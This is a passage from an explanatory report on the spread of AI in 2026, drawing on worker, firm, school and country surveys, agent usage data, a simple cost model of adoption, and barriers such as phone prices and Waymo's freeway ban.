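As with the adoption lags of earlier technologies, the size of the lead depends on the starting dates. Hobbyists and small businesses were buying personal computers in 1977, and OpenAI sold access to a text-generating model in 2020. Moving the dates by a few years would not reverse the lead.

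A more serious limit is that the first users of the three technologies faced very different costs. An IBM PC cost more than $1,500 in 1981 without a monitor, and an early internet user needed a computer, a modem and a telephone line. ChatGPT was free to anyone with a phone or a computer. It would be fairer to compare ChatGPT with another free service that ran on equipment people already owned, such as web search or social media. The comparison also covers only how many people used each technology.

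The economists' comparison covers only the United States, and AI's lead over the internet looks larger worldwide. Microsoft's figure of 18.8 percent is for about three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. The internet did not reach a similar share of the world's population until about 2006 or 2007, more than ten years after 1995. The internet figures count people of all ages while Microsoft's leaves out children and older people, but that difference is too small to explain a gap of about eight years. A larger lead abroad makes sense because AI runs on existing networks, which most of the world lacked in 1995.

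## How much do people and firms use AI, and for what?

Most people who use AI at work use it for a few tasks, and most firms that have adopted it use it in only a few departments. A much smaller group, mostly programmers and AI company staff, delegates a large part of its work to AI. Headline adoption rates, such as the 45 percent of American workers who use generative AI for their jobs, count light and heavy users the same way.

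### Occupations and tasks

The most detailed evidence comes from the Real-Time Population Survey. Between August 2025 and May 2026, its economists asked nearly 14,000 American workers which parts of their jobs they used AI for. According to their St. Louis Fed study, they took the list of tasks from O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Labor Department. It lists about 2,000 detailed work activities, from preparing research reports to driving trucks, and rates how much each matters in an occupation. The full list was too long for a survey, so the economists showed each worker the ten most important activities for their occupation. Workers ticked the ones they performed, 4.7 on average, and then the ones that AI regularly helped them with.

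At least a fifth of workers use AI at all for their job in more than 80 percent of occupations, and at least half do in about 40 percent of them. Adoption rates are much lower for individual tasks, measured as the share of people performing a task who use AI for it. This rate is above 20 percent for more than 40 percent of tasks, above 50 percent for fewer than 3 percent, and above 70 percent for none. Economists have called this adoption "widespread but shallow".

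| Highest adoption | Workers using AI | Lowest adoption | Workers using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and information research scientists | 87% | Animal caretakers | 5% |
| Information security analysts | 85% | Receptionists and information clerks | 8% |
| Network and computer systems administrators | 82% | Licensed practical and vocational nurses | 10% |
| Computer programmers | 81% | Painters and paperhangers | 10% |
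| Public relations specialists | 80% | General maintenance and repair workers | 11% |
| Personal financial advisors | 80% | Fast food and counter workers | 11% |

Respondents most often reported using AI to read documents for technical information and to prepare research reports, at 61 percent each. None reported using it to drive trucks, collect specimens from patients or arrange deliveries. Some tasks had as few as 20 responses, so the highest and lowest figures are rough. If 10 percent of the people who arrange deliveries used AI for it, a random sample of 20 would include no users about one time in eight. The broad pattern is more reliable, since occupations ranked in much the same order from one survey round to the next.

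A programmer counts as a user if AI helps with at least one task, so 81 percent of people in an occupation can be users even if no more than 70 percent use AI for any single task. For example, if people did five tasks each and had an independent 30 percent chance of using AI for each, 83 percent would use it for at least one.

In practice, a worker's chances of using AI for different tasks are far from independent, because some people use AI much more than others. The task explains only 11 percent of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. Adding the worker's identity raises that to 44 percent, while adding only the worker's age, sex, race and education raises it to 13 percent. Many occupations therefore include people who use AI for much of their job and colleagues with the same duties who never use it.

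The survey probably undercounts use somewhat. Respondents can report only the AI they notice, so they may not count a writing suggestion inside an email program. The survey also records whether AI regularly helps with a task, but not how much of the task AI does. An analyst who has AI tidy the wording of a report and one who has it write the whole report give the same answer.

### What workers ask AI to do

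The Census Bureau reported a higher overall rate in August 2026, with 55 percent of workers using AI on the job. According to CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* (2026), the most common use was searching for information or technical help, at 37 percent. Drafting text and generating ideas followed at 32 percent each, and interpreting, translating or summarising information at 31 percent. People used to do much of this work with a search engine and a word processor. About a third of users said AI shortened their work by one to two hours.

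AI use looks more concentrated in companies' chat records than in the survey. The ten biggest tasks make up 46 to 61 percent of use in the records of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but only 22 percent in the survey. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, found that 36 percent of conversations with Claude in August 2025 concerned computing and mathematics. That share may partly reflect who chooses Claude. But the St. Louis Fed economists argue that the usual way of sorting chats also exaggerates concentration, because the sorting software usually has the text but not the user's occupation, and so tends to choose generic labels. It files more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations under editing written material, although only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that task. Most people who edit text are preparing something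 else, such as a legal document.

### Use inside firms

Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed a special supplement to the Census Bureau's business survey, run from November 2025 to January 2026. They found that 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function. Of those firms, 57 percent used it in three or fewer, most often sales and marketing, strategy, and IT. About one American firm in thirteen therefore used AI in four or more functions.

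According to the supplement, workers used AI in 23 percent of firms, mainly for writing, analysing documents and searching for information. In 65 percent of those firms, they used it for three or fewer tasks. Some of these firms had not adopted AI in any business function, so their employees had presumably started using it on their own.

Two-thirds of firms used AI to help workers with their tasks, and only 2 percent reported cutting jobs. Firms that had deployed AI in their business functions and invested in it were more likely to have falling employment. Workers' own use of AI was not linked to falling employment once the economists accounted for the firm's deployment. Deeper deployment may replace people, or firms already cutting costs may be more interested in AI.

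The four-country executive survey that found 69 percent of firms using AI also found that executives used it lightly and mostly reported no effect on jobs or productivity. Yotzov and colleagues report that more than two-thirds of the executives used AI themselves in a typical week, but average use was 1.5 hours, less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week. More than 90 percent said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89 percent said it had not affected productivity.

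The productivity question was about sales per employee, which is too coarse a measure to show small gains. If a fifth of a firm's staff each saved an hour a week, the firm would gain half a percent of its working time, and ordinary changes in sales would easily hide that. So the answers rule out large effects at most firms, but not modest ones.

The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years. American employees in a parallel survey expect it to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent. Neither group had much experience to base its forecast on, since almost none of the executives had yet seen an effect. They answered by January 2026, before AI agents became much more popular that year.

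OpenAI's records show faster growth. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that organisations buy and manage centrally. The total number of output tokens, the small chunks of text that a model generates, rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It rose about fourfold among organisations that were already customers by June 2025, so they accounted for roughly half of the growth.

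Tokens are an imperfect measure of depth of use, because a model that writes longer answers produces more tokens for the same question. Use accelerated in early 2026 across organisations that had adopted at different times, which suggests a change in the product or the models more than each firm gradually learning to use them. OpenAI employed or paid everyone who wrote the paper.

Six months after the average organisation in the study adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, managers and directors made up about 24 percent of weekly users, and engineers and technical staff about 11 percent. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at their firm, while executives sent fewer than average. In a given week, more than half of users asked for help with documentation or technical writing, and nearly half asked for help with technical digital work. The customers are unusually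 large. Among American public companies, the median one with ChatGPT Enterprise had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for the median one without it. Larger companies were more likely to adopt it but used it less per employee.

### Access without use

Employees don't always use the AI tools their firms buy. *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, a review by aleximas of research up to February 2026, describes a study of 100,000 engineers at 500 firms that bought AI coding tools. Only about half of the engineers had started using the tools 18 months after their firm adopted them.

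A trial in Tennessee schools tested the effect of access more cleanly because it removed nearly every practical obstacle to use. Oreopoulos and Low (2026, *One Click Away*) randomly assigned grades in 18 middle schools over two years to practise mathematics on the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The students were below grade level and practised in compulsory sessions with a teacher present. The tutor was free to them, was one click away from each exercise, and gave hints instead of answers.

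In the second year, 96 percent of the students sent the AI tutor at least one message, so a survey asking whether they had ever used one would have shown almost universal adoption. But the median student wrote to it on about one practice day in three, and in 17 percent of the sessions that included a mistake. Most messages were very short answers to the tutor's questions or clicks on suggested prompts, and 14.5 percent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

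Test scores rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the gain that earlier research suggests for Khan Academy without the AI. The trial could not separate the tutor's effect from the effect of practice, so the tutor may have helped the students who did talk to it. Students would probably have used a chatbot more if it simply gave them the answers, but they might not have learned more.

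*Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports similar behavior among younger children in two trials of an AI reading platform. Nearly half of the children working without a human tutor never used the platform, even though their schools set aside time for it, and the others averaged two to five minutes a week. Assigning an adult to encourage them added one to four minutes.

### The heaviest users

A small share of users accounts for much of the work AI does. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT with Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other work. The table covers people who used either product in the 28 days to June 11, 2026.

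| Users | Share who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| People with personal accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| People with organisational accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | Nearly all | 99.8% |

By these figures, the average Codex user with an organisational account generated roughly ten times as many tokens in Codex as the average user did in ChatGPT. For personal accounts the ratio was at least twenty. Some of the difference arises because an agent writes code, checks it and tries again, but Codex users also asked for much bigger pieces of work.

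Usage is also skewed within occupations. Among engineers at organisations outside OpenAI, Codex produced 88 percent of all output tokens, yet the average engineer got only 27 percent of their tokens from it. Most engineers had not started using Codex, but its users generated so many tokens that they dominated the total. Total tokens therefore overstate how many engineers had moved to agents.

Use of more ordinary tools is also concentrated. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) reports on a system that searches and summarises patient records. The most intensive fifth of its 2,635 users, ranked by tasks per day of use, carried out 59 percent of the tasks. One in eight of these heavy users used the tool on only one day, so intensive use wasn't always habitual.

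Spending varies even more. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026) examines 39 organisations on a public leaderboard for users of AI coding assistants. Their token spending over 120 days ranged from $85 to $118,000. All had volunteered and 20 had only one account, so the range shows how much spending can differ among enthusiasts but not what a typical firm spends.

Anthropic says that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, average 20 hours a week with the tool, or about half a working week. That is about 13 times as long as the executives in the four-country survey spent with AI, but the two figures may not be comparable because an agent can work unattended.

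It is harder to tell how many people use the newest models instead of cheaper ones. Johnston and colleagues compared products rather than models, and a person can run a cheap model in Codex or an expensive one in ChatGPT. The evidence about businesses that connect Claude to their own software is indirect. Appel and colleagues found that price had little influence on what these businesses used Claude for, and that their most common tasks tended to cost more than the rarer ones. Heavy business users probably pay for capability when it matters to them, whereas many casual users use whatever model the free app provides.

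### AI companies as their own customers

AI developers use AI more deeply than any other group in these data. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code contributed at Anthropic in September 2026, according to TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Progress can't have risen nearly as much, because code is now easy to produce in bulk and people still have to decide what to build and review the result.

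Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February (Campbell, September 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). This estimate is weaker evidence than the figure for code because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work that Claude "led". Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had reason to choose impressive measures, but its code figures come from a securities filing, where false statements carry legal penalties.

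Deep use of AI can extend beyond programming, as it has at OpenAI. Johnston and colleagues found that the company's legal and recruiting teams hardly used Codex in January 2026. By early April Codex produced about 20 percent of the tokens in such departments, and within another month about 75 percent. On June 11 the median employee had agents running for 2.5 hours. The top 1 percent averaged about 71 hours of agent work a day, the equivalent of three agents running around the clock. Nearly 29 percent of OpenAI's Codex users ran five or more agents at once at some point that week, while two-thirds of those at other organisations never ran more than one.

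Few workplaces resemble OpenAI, where staff can use the models without limit, receive training, and work alongside the people who build the tools. Their experience is good evidence that lawyers and recruiters can find a lot of work for agents, but it is a poor guide to how soon lawyers elsewhere will do so.

### Is use getting deeper?

According to the St. Louis Fed's survey, the average weekly hours that workers who use AI spend with it hardly changed between November 2024 and May 2026, while hours of use outside work rose slightly.

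But individual workers could have increased their use even though average hours per user stayed flat, because the share of workers using AI grew from about 31 to 45 percent during that period, and newcomers may use it less than people who started early. If nobody stopped using AI and newcomers spend half as much time with it as the original users did at the start, the original users must have increased their time by about 23 percent to keep the average flat.

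Hours are also becoming a worse measure of depth, because a person can delegate a long task to an agent in a few minutes. Anthropic (2026) has said that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. Johnston and colleagues instead estimated how long an experienced person would need for the tasks that people with personal accounts gave to Codex. In December 2025, 2.1 percent of these users sent at least one request estimated to need eight or more hours of human work. In May 2026, 25.6 percent did. An AI model made the estimates from a small sample of users who had agreed to share their data, so the exact levels are uncertain, but an error would have to change a great deal over time to produce a twelvefold rise.

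People also seem to use AI for more tasks as they gain experience. In the St. Louis Fed data, workers who had already been using AI six months earlier used it for about 0.4 more tasks than newer users in comparable jobs. Early adopters may just be keener on AI, so the economists also compared people in the same broad occupation whose tasks differed. Workers were more likely to use AI for a given task if their other tasks were ones it commonly helps with. That fits the idea that skill with AI carries over from one task to another, although keener people might also choose jobs with such tasks.

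Overall, AI in 2026 most resembles the microwave oven among the four end states. A large share of people use it, but most use it for only a minor part of their day. Programming is becoming more like hybrid corn, which almost completely took over one kind of farming, but many engineers outside the AI companies have not yet switched. There is no sign in these data that people are abandoning AI, and nobody outside the AI companies yet depends on it nearly as much as factories came to depend on electricity.

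Depth of use is rising, but mostly among people who already use AI heavily. This could continue, with a small group delegating ever larger projects while everyone else asks occasional questions. The task index is the best measure of whether use is broadening. If AI were becoming as widely used as electricity, the share of tasks for which most workers use it would climb well above its present 3 percent. Total tokens, by contrast, could keep multiplying even if only the heaviest users changed their habits.

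## What decides whether an AI capability spreads widely?

An AI capability spreads widely when it is worth using for many people across many tasks. The price of the model is often much lower than the cost of checking its work, dealing with its mistakes or fitting it into existing systems. Those costs vary enormously between jobs, which helps explain why some programmers hand AI most of their work while other people with the same subscription ask it occasional questions.

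### A simple rule for adoption

A user's average gain from giving a task to AI is

G = V - p - c - eL - S/n

V is the value of the work that AI saves, p is the price of running the model, and c is the cost of checking the result. The error rate, e, is the share of tasks in which a mistake gets past the check, and L is the loss from each such mistake, so eL is the expected loss per task. S is the one-off setup cost, such as the cost of connecting the model to a firm's software and training staff, and n is the number of tasks over which that cost is spread. The user adopts the AI if G is above zero.

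Suppose three firms could use AI to summarise documents. The figures are invented, in dollars per document.

| | Ordinary firm | Firm with costly mistakes | Firm with few documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of work saved (V) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Running price (p) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Checking (c) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Expected loss from mistakes (eL) | 2% × 100 = 2 | 2% × 5,000 = 100 | 2% × 100 = 2 |
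| Setup per document (S/n) | 10,000 / 1,000 = 10 | 10,000 / 1,000 = 10 | 10,000 / 100 = 100 |
| Gain (G) | 2.50 | -95.50 | -87.50 |

Only the ordinary firm adopts. A free model would add 50 cents to each firm's gain, and the other two would still lose heavily.

The firm with costly mistakes needs a more accurate model or a better check. To break even, it would have to let through fewer than 9 mistakes in 10,000 documents, instead of 200. It would also struggle to know when a model had become that good, because being 95 percent sure takes about 3,300 documents in a row without a mistake, and the firm has only 1,000.

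A better model would not make adoption worthwhile for the firm with few documents. Even if the model were free, never made a mistake and needed no checking, the firm would spend $100 per document on setup to save $20. With the current model, it would break even only if setup cost $1,250 or less, or if it had at least 800 documents.

The error rate should include only the mistakes AI makes beyond those people already make. If a firm's own staff let through a costly mistake in 2 percent of documents, AI with the same rate would add no loss. The person who decides whether to use AI may not bear the loss from its mistakes. An employee using a free chatbot may ignore a loss that would fall on the employer, and a hospital's mistake may harm a patient.

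Breadth of use depends on how many people have at least one task with a positive gain, and depth on how many such tasks each person has. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe needs almost no setup, can judge the answer at a glance and loses little if it is bad. The gain is positive even though V is small, so this kind of use could reach a billion people quickly. It is a poor guide to adoption in jobs where the other terms are large. The rule applies only to people who can obtain the capability, since outsiders can't buy a model at any price if its developer withholds it.

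### Predicted and actual adoption

Task exposure scores roughly measure V without the costs. In the St. Louis Fed study of American workers, some of these scores explain about half the variation in adoption across occupations and tasks. The jobs where the scores predict adoption poorly can help identify the costs.

Medical secretaries and administrative assistants show the clearest gap between predicted and actual AI use. Exposure scores predicted that 61 percent of them would use AI, but 16.8 percent did. Much of their work consists of letters, forms and appointments, which chatbots handle well, but it involves sensitive patient records. Adoption is also lower than predicted for prescribing treatments and for checking documents for accuracy and compliance. The economists point to privacy rules and the consequences of errors.

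That explanation is plausible, but it is an inference from the type of work. Only 8 percent of receptionists and information clerks use AI, though many of them never see a medical record. Employers' choice of software and time spent with visitors may also limit AI use among medical secretaries.

Privacy risk is part of L, because one leak of patient records can cost far more than the time AI saves is worth. A hospital can reduce this risk by buying a system that works inside its own records, but setup costs more.

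Organisations can also respond to costly mistakes with more careful checks. Suppose the firm that loses $5,000 per mistake spends $12 on checking each document instead of $5, and this cuts the mistakes that get through to one in 10,000. Its loss per document falls from $95.50 to $3. If it also has 10,000 documents instead of 1,000, setup falls to $1 per document and the firm gains $6 on each. Large organisations may therefore adopt AI for high-stakes work on which smaller ones would lose money.

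### Why software came early

Programming has several advantages, and the most important is probably that code is easy to check. A programmer can run AI-written code at once, and automated tests can try it on hundreds of cases in seconds. If the code fails, the programmer can restore the previous version, so most mistakes do little harm as long as someone finds them before release. Mathematical proofs written in a formal language are even easier to check, because a program can verify every step.

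Checking a summary of a long contract is much harder. Someone who wants to be sure the summary omits nothing important has to read the contract, which may take as long as writing the summary would have. In that case, the AI saves little work.

High stakes need not prevent adoption if AI's output is quick to check. Workers use AI to research laws and legal precedents more than exposure scores predict, although lawyers can face penalties for citing cases that don't exist. A lawyer can look up a cited case in a few minutes, but finding a relevant case that AI missed takes longer. The same tool may therefore be worth using to suggest precedents but not to confirm that there are no others.

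Programmers also adopted AI early because they work on screens and because AI developers, who are programmers themselves, built tools for the work they knew best. Companies' behaviour suggests that the advantage is large. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that about two in ten organisations were scaling up their use of coding agents. Nearly a third had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with such tools.

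Software still has mistakes that are hard to find. Tests catch only the faults someone thought to test for, and a security flaw may stay hidden until an attacker uses it. AI adoption is therefore likely to be slower for code that runs a bank's payments than for a prototype, even if the same programmer writes both.

### Workers who can experiment

Some workers use AI far more than exposure scores predict. In the St. Louis Fed data, adoption was roughly double the predicted rate among computer and office machine repairers (75.7 percent), special education teachers (70.9 percent) and laundry and dry-cleaning workers (49.0 percent). These jobs involve manual or face-to-face work, but they also involve planning, writing and looking things up. The economists suggest that workers with more freedom in how they do their jobs find uses that the scores don't capture. The figure for laundry workers is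 probably rough, because a sample of 14,000 workers is unlikely to include more than a few dozen of them.

*From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) tested the idea with a larger European sample, using face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 countries, mostly from the first half of 2024. Overall, 12 percent used generative AI at work. The share rose from 1.5 percent in the least exposed fifth of occupations to nearly 25 percent in the most exposed fifth. Exposure therefore mattered a great deal, but most workers in even the most exposed occupations did not use generative AI at work.

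Henseke then compared workers within the same occupations. High exposure was more likely to lead to use among people with higher education, people whose tasks required complex thinking, and employees who had a say in their organisation's decisions. Control over the order, method and speed of one's own tasks made no clear difference once the analysis included the other factors. Influence over how an organisation works may matter more than control over one's own tasks, perhaps because employees with that influence can get a tool approved or change the process around it.

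Men were also more likely than women to use AI, by 7.5 percentage points in the most exposed occupations after adjusting for education, job content and industry. Henseke notes that later research found much smaller gaps by late 2025, so women may have adopted AI later without facing a lasting barrier.

Practice with AI makes it quicker to try on another task, because the user has already learned to write clear instructions and spot typical mistakes. The benefit seems to extend beyond the job, since the St. Louis Fed economists found that workers whose jobs suit AI are also more likely to use it outside work. In a Danish study that Henseke cites, the most common reason employees gave for not adopting AI was that they needed training. A free trial doesn't remove this barrier, because learning to use AI still takes time.

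### Barriers that firms name

British firms seldom blame regulation for holding back their use of AI. In June 2026 the ONS, Britain's statistics office, asked firms with at least ten employees what had prevented or delayed adoption in the previous three months, and 41 percent reported no barriers. Lack of expertise was among the most common barriers, especially in firms with 100 to 249 employees, where 18 percent named it. Between 7 and 14 percent named cost, depending on firm size. Fewer named employees' concerns, regulation or a lack of suitable products.

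An earlier ONS analysis found that the most common obstacles were difficulty in finding a use for AI, cost, and lack of expertise. A firm that can't find a use for AI has no V to put into the rule, which may explain some of the 41 percent. Only 35 percent of these firms use AI, so even if every user reported no barrier, at least 6 percent of firms neither use AI nor named a barrier.

Rules may still matter more than these answers suggest. The survey covers firms from many industries, and few of them prescribe drugs or drive passengers. A rule that only 3 percent of firms mentioned could decide whether a capability spreads if those are the only firms that would want it.

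Larger firms can spread the setup cost of AI over more tasks. In the ONS survey, 49 percent of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 28 percent of those with fewer than ten. But among the firms using AI, 17 percent of the smallest described their use as extensive, compared with 9 percent of the largest. Multiplying the two rates suggests that 4 to 5 percent of all firms in each group use AI extensively. Large firms find it easier to start, perhaps because one department with enough work can justify the expense, while a tiny firm that adopts AI can change most of its work at once. The comparison is rough because large firms were more often unsure how much AI they used.

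Agents are harder to set up than chatbots because they need permission to act inside a firm's systems and someone to supervise them. The gap in agent use between large and small firms is widening. In a McKinsey survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, 40 percent of organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier, while the share of smaller organisations stayed at 22 percent. McKinsey sells advice on using AI, and its respondents are unlikely to be typical, but the change within its survey is consistent with setup costs being a bigger obstacle for smaller firms.

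Researchers disagree about whether firms that adopt AI are already more productive. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives in four countries and found that AI use was higher among more productive firms. The Bennett School at the University of Cambridge (2026) found that productivity was distributed almost identically among British adopters and non-adopters. Good management may matter more, since the UK's Office for National Statistics found that better-managed firms were more likely to adopt AI. A well-run firm with modest sales per worker could still be good at choosing a tool and training people to use it.

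### Schools with AI but no plan for it

Almost all American schools adopted AI before most of them had made the changes that complement it, such as writing a policy or teaching differently. *AI Diffusion Gaps* (Campos and Singleton, 2026) surveyed 1,254 school principals between December 2025 and February 2026. Ninety percent said teachers at their school were using generative AI by June 2025, up from about 20 percent two years earlier. Staff at about 64 percent of schools had received some training, and 58 percent of schools had no written policy on AI. Eighty-eight percent of principals said AI never or very rarely replaced whole-class teaching.

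The dates come from principals' memories, and some are probably too early, since principals reported use in 6 percent of schools by June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out. Fewer than 2 percent of the schools in the original sample took part. The researchers offered randomly chosen principals more money to respond, and the main differences between schools stayed the same as more reluctant principals joined, which is some reassurance that the low response rate did not distort them.

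Teachers can use a chatbot to plan lessons without help, but changing how students learn requires training, guidance and supervision. A school can therefore rationally allow AI lesson planning and never attempt the larger change. Campos and Singleton measured how far schools had integrated AI with an index of policies, training, use and future plans. Schools with more disadvantaged students scored slightly lower. Private schools scored about 0.4 standard deviations below ordinary public schools, and charter schools, which are publicly funded but run independently, scored about 0.3 below.

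School district size accounted for roughly a third of the gap between richer and poorer public schools, while spending per pupil predicted little. A large district can write one policy and one training course for dozens of schools, so each school has less setup work. Private schools usually have no district to do this, and their greater freedom to choose did not make up for the lack of one.

The obstacles that principals named, such as cost, student misuse and teachers' lack of skill, poorly predicted how far their schools had integrated AI. Schools whose principals believed that AI had improved learning scored half a standard deviation higher on integration, and schools with a teacher who championed AI scored about 0.2 higher. Belief may be partly a result of integration, because a principal whose school uses AI well has more reason to think it works. Still, surveys of barriers may mislead,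 because schools that overcame an obstacle may report it as often as schools it stopped. Removing the most commonly named obstacle might therefore change very little.

### Computers, training and language

Differences between European countries in the use of generative AI at work depend heavily on how many people work at a computer. In Henseke's data, use ranged from under 3 percent in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. In Romania and Portugal, even workers in occupations highly exposed to AI rarely used it. The link between exposure and use was strongest in countries where many workers used computers nearly all the time, with a correlation of 0.88.

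Among countries with similar computer use, those that gave more workers training were better at turning exposure to AI into use of it, with a correlation of 0.49. The correlation was 0.41 for the share of demanding, non-routine work and almost zero for economic output per worker. Henseke concludes that the gap is between countries that use digital technology heavily and those that use it little, not between rich and poor ones.

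This conclusion probably understates the importance of wealth. Rich countries have more office work and more computers, so adjusting for computer use removes much of any effect of wealth. With only 35 countries, the true correlation with training could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7. Training also strengthened the link between exposure and use among individual workers, but this pattern was no longer statistically clear once Henseke accounted for education, task content and influence at work. Countries with good training systems may likewise have other advantages. Education and training raised adoption most in simulations by Wang and colleagues, which is consistent with the country comparison, but neither tests what happens when a government pays for more training.

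A model that handles a language badly makes more mistakes in it, and users have to spend longer finding and correcting them. Microsoft researchers estimated that this lowers AI use by about 20 percent, a modest effect next to the more than eightfold difference between Luxembourg and Bosnia. South Korea's experience with better models suggests that developers can reduce the effect without building anything in the country itself.

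### Phones are becoming more expensive

Most people in poorer countries need a phone to use AI, and AI is making phones more expensive. Data centres need large quantities of the memory chips that phones also use, and the market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of available memory capacity. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026) reports that IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29 percent in 2026. IDC also expects shipments of phones and computers to each fall about 14 percent that year, and to fall further in 2027.

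Cheap phones are affected most. IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Part of that drop comes from the $200 cutoff, since a $170 phone would cost $219 after a 29 percent increase and no longer be counted, even if just as many people bought it. But a buyer who can't afford the extra $49 loses access to AI along with the phone's other uses.

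People can keep using the phones they own for years, and an old phone is good enough for a chatbot because the model runs in a data centre. The memory shortage is therefore more likely to delay new users than to drive out existing ones. It will have its largest effect where many people are still buying their first smartphone, which is also where AI use is lowest. New memory factories could end the shortage, but they take years to build.

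### Driverless cars

Driverless cars face costs that barely exist for chatbots, even though they seem to make fewer serious mistakes than people. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the company found its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo analysed its own record and chose which human drivers to count as comparable, but even if its true crash rate were twice what it calculated, its cars would still have 64 percent fewer injury crashes.

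Under the adoption rule, replacing a human driver with a Waymo car reduces the expected loss from injuries. Yet on November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no vehicles collided. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of November it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to the car site Carscoops.

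Regulators may reasonably care about more than average crash rates. A fault in Waymo's software can appear in every car that meets the same situation, unlike a single human driver's mistake in ignoring a closure. Injury statistics from ordinary driving are also weak evidence about rare events such as police roadblocks, because few of the miles driven included them. The California ban covered one state, but Waymo had a reason to stop freeway rides everywhere because its cars share software.

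Liability also concentrates losses in one company. When human drivers crash, thousands of separate drivers and insurers bear the cost. A driverless taxi company answers for its whole fleet and can lose its permission to operate after one bad incident. If such an incident happens once in a million rides and costs the company $5 million in lost business, it adds an average of $5 to the cost of each ride, although passengers are much safer than with a human driver. Clearer rules about what triggers a suspension could lower that cost without any change to the cars.

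The company also has to set up each city separately, with vehicles, sensors, charging, cleaning, depots, and staff to rescue cars that get stuck. If preparing a city costs $50 million and the company expects 10 million rides there, setup adds $5 to each ride. In a town with 200,000 rides, the same expense would add $250. Setup might cost less in a small town, but it would have to cost 98 percent less to match the city. Chatbots don't need local setup because every user can open the same website.

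As of November 18, Waymo was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Americans make several billion car trips a week, so Waymo's share is on the order of one in ten thousand. The cars' safety record would support far more rides, but how quickly Waymo can expand depends on vehicles, depots and permits.

### Which barriers fall as models improve

The table lists the barriers in order, starting with those that better models lower most directly and ending with those they hardly affect. The order is a judgement based on the evidence about jobs, firms, schools, countries and cars.

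| Barrier | Part of the rule | What better models do |
|---|---|---|
| Running price | p | Lower it quickly, for a given level of ability |
| Mistakes in work that is cheap to check, and in poorly supported languages | e and c | Lower them directly |
| Connecting AI to existing systems | S | Lower part of it, as agents do more of the technical work |
| Learning to use AI and finding uses for it | S and V | Lower them somewhat, but people still need practice |
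| Checking work that has no quick test | c | Lower it slowly, as users build up a record of reliability |
| Privacy and the loss from each mistake | L | Reduce the number of mistakes, but not the damage from each |
| Permission and liability | L and access | Supply evidence, but lawmakers and courts decide |
| Devices, vehicles and sites | S and access | Leave them mostly unchanged |

Developers and chipmakers keep reducing the price of running AI models, often very fast, but it is the least important factor for most users. Forecasts that rely on falling prices will therefore tend to overstate adoption. Price matters more for agents that run for hours, and for tasks worth only a few cents each, such as sorting millions of messages.

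Lower error rates matter most where mistakes are costly but each user has many tasks. If the error rate of the firm that loses $5,000 per mistake fell tenfold, from 2 to 0.2 percent, its expected loss from mistakes would drop from $100 to $10 per document. Adopting would then leave it $5.50 worse off per document instead of $95.50, so it still would not adopt. If it also had 10,000 documents instead of 1,000, it would gain $3.50 per document. Steady improvement in models could therefore produce little adoption for years and then a sudden rise, as more firms go from a small loss to a small gain.

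The effect of setup costs is the hardest to predict. Agents that can write the software connecting AI to a firm's records could make adoption practical for many small firms, and this would raise the potential level of adoption more than another fall in the price of running models. But much of the setup work is agreeing on who may see which records, deciding who is responsible for mistakes and persuading staff to work differently. Schools had capable models but still lacked policies and training.

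The barriers at the bottom can also change, but on a different schedule. A legislature can settle liability in one session or leave it unclear for decades, and a regulator can lift a freeway ban in a day. The supply of vehicles and devices depends on factories, which respond slowly to prices. For phones, more demand for AI currently raises the barrier.

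## Will AI spread faster than earlier general-purpose technologies?

AI assistants have reached more people in their first few years than personal computers or the internet did, so AI is already spreading faster by number of users. It is harder to say whether AI will change work more quickly than electricity did. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the best-known case that it will not. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

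### Why it might take decades

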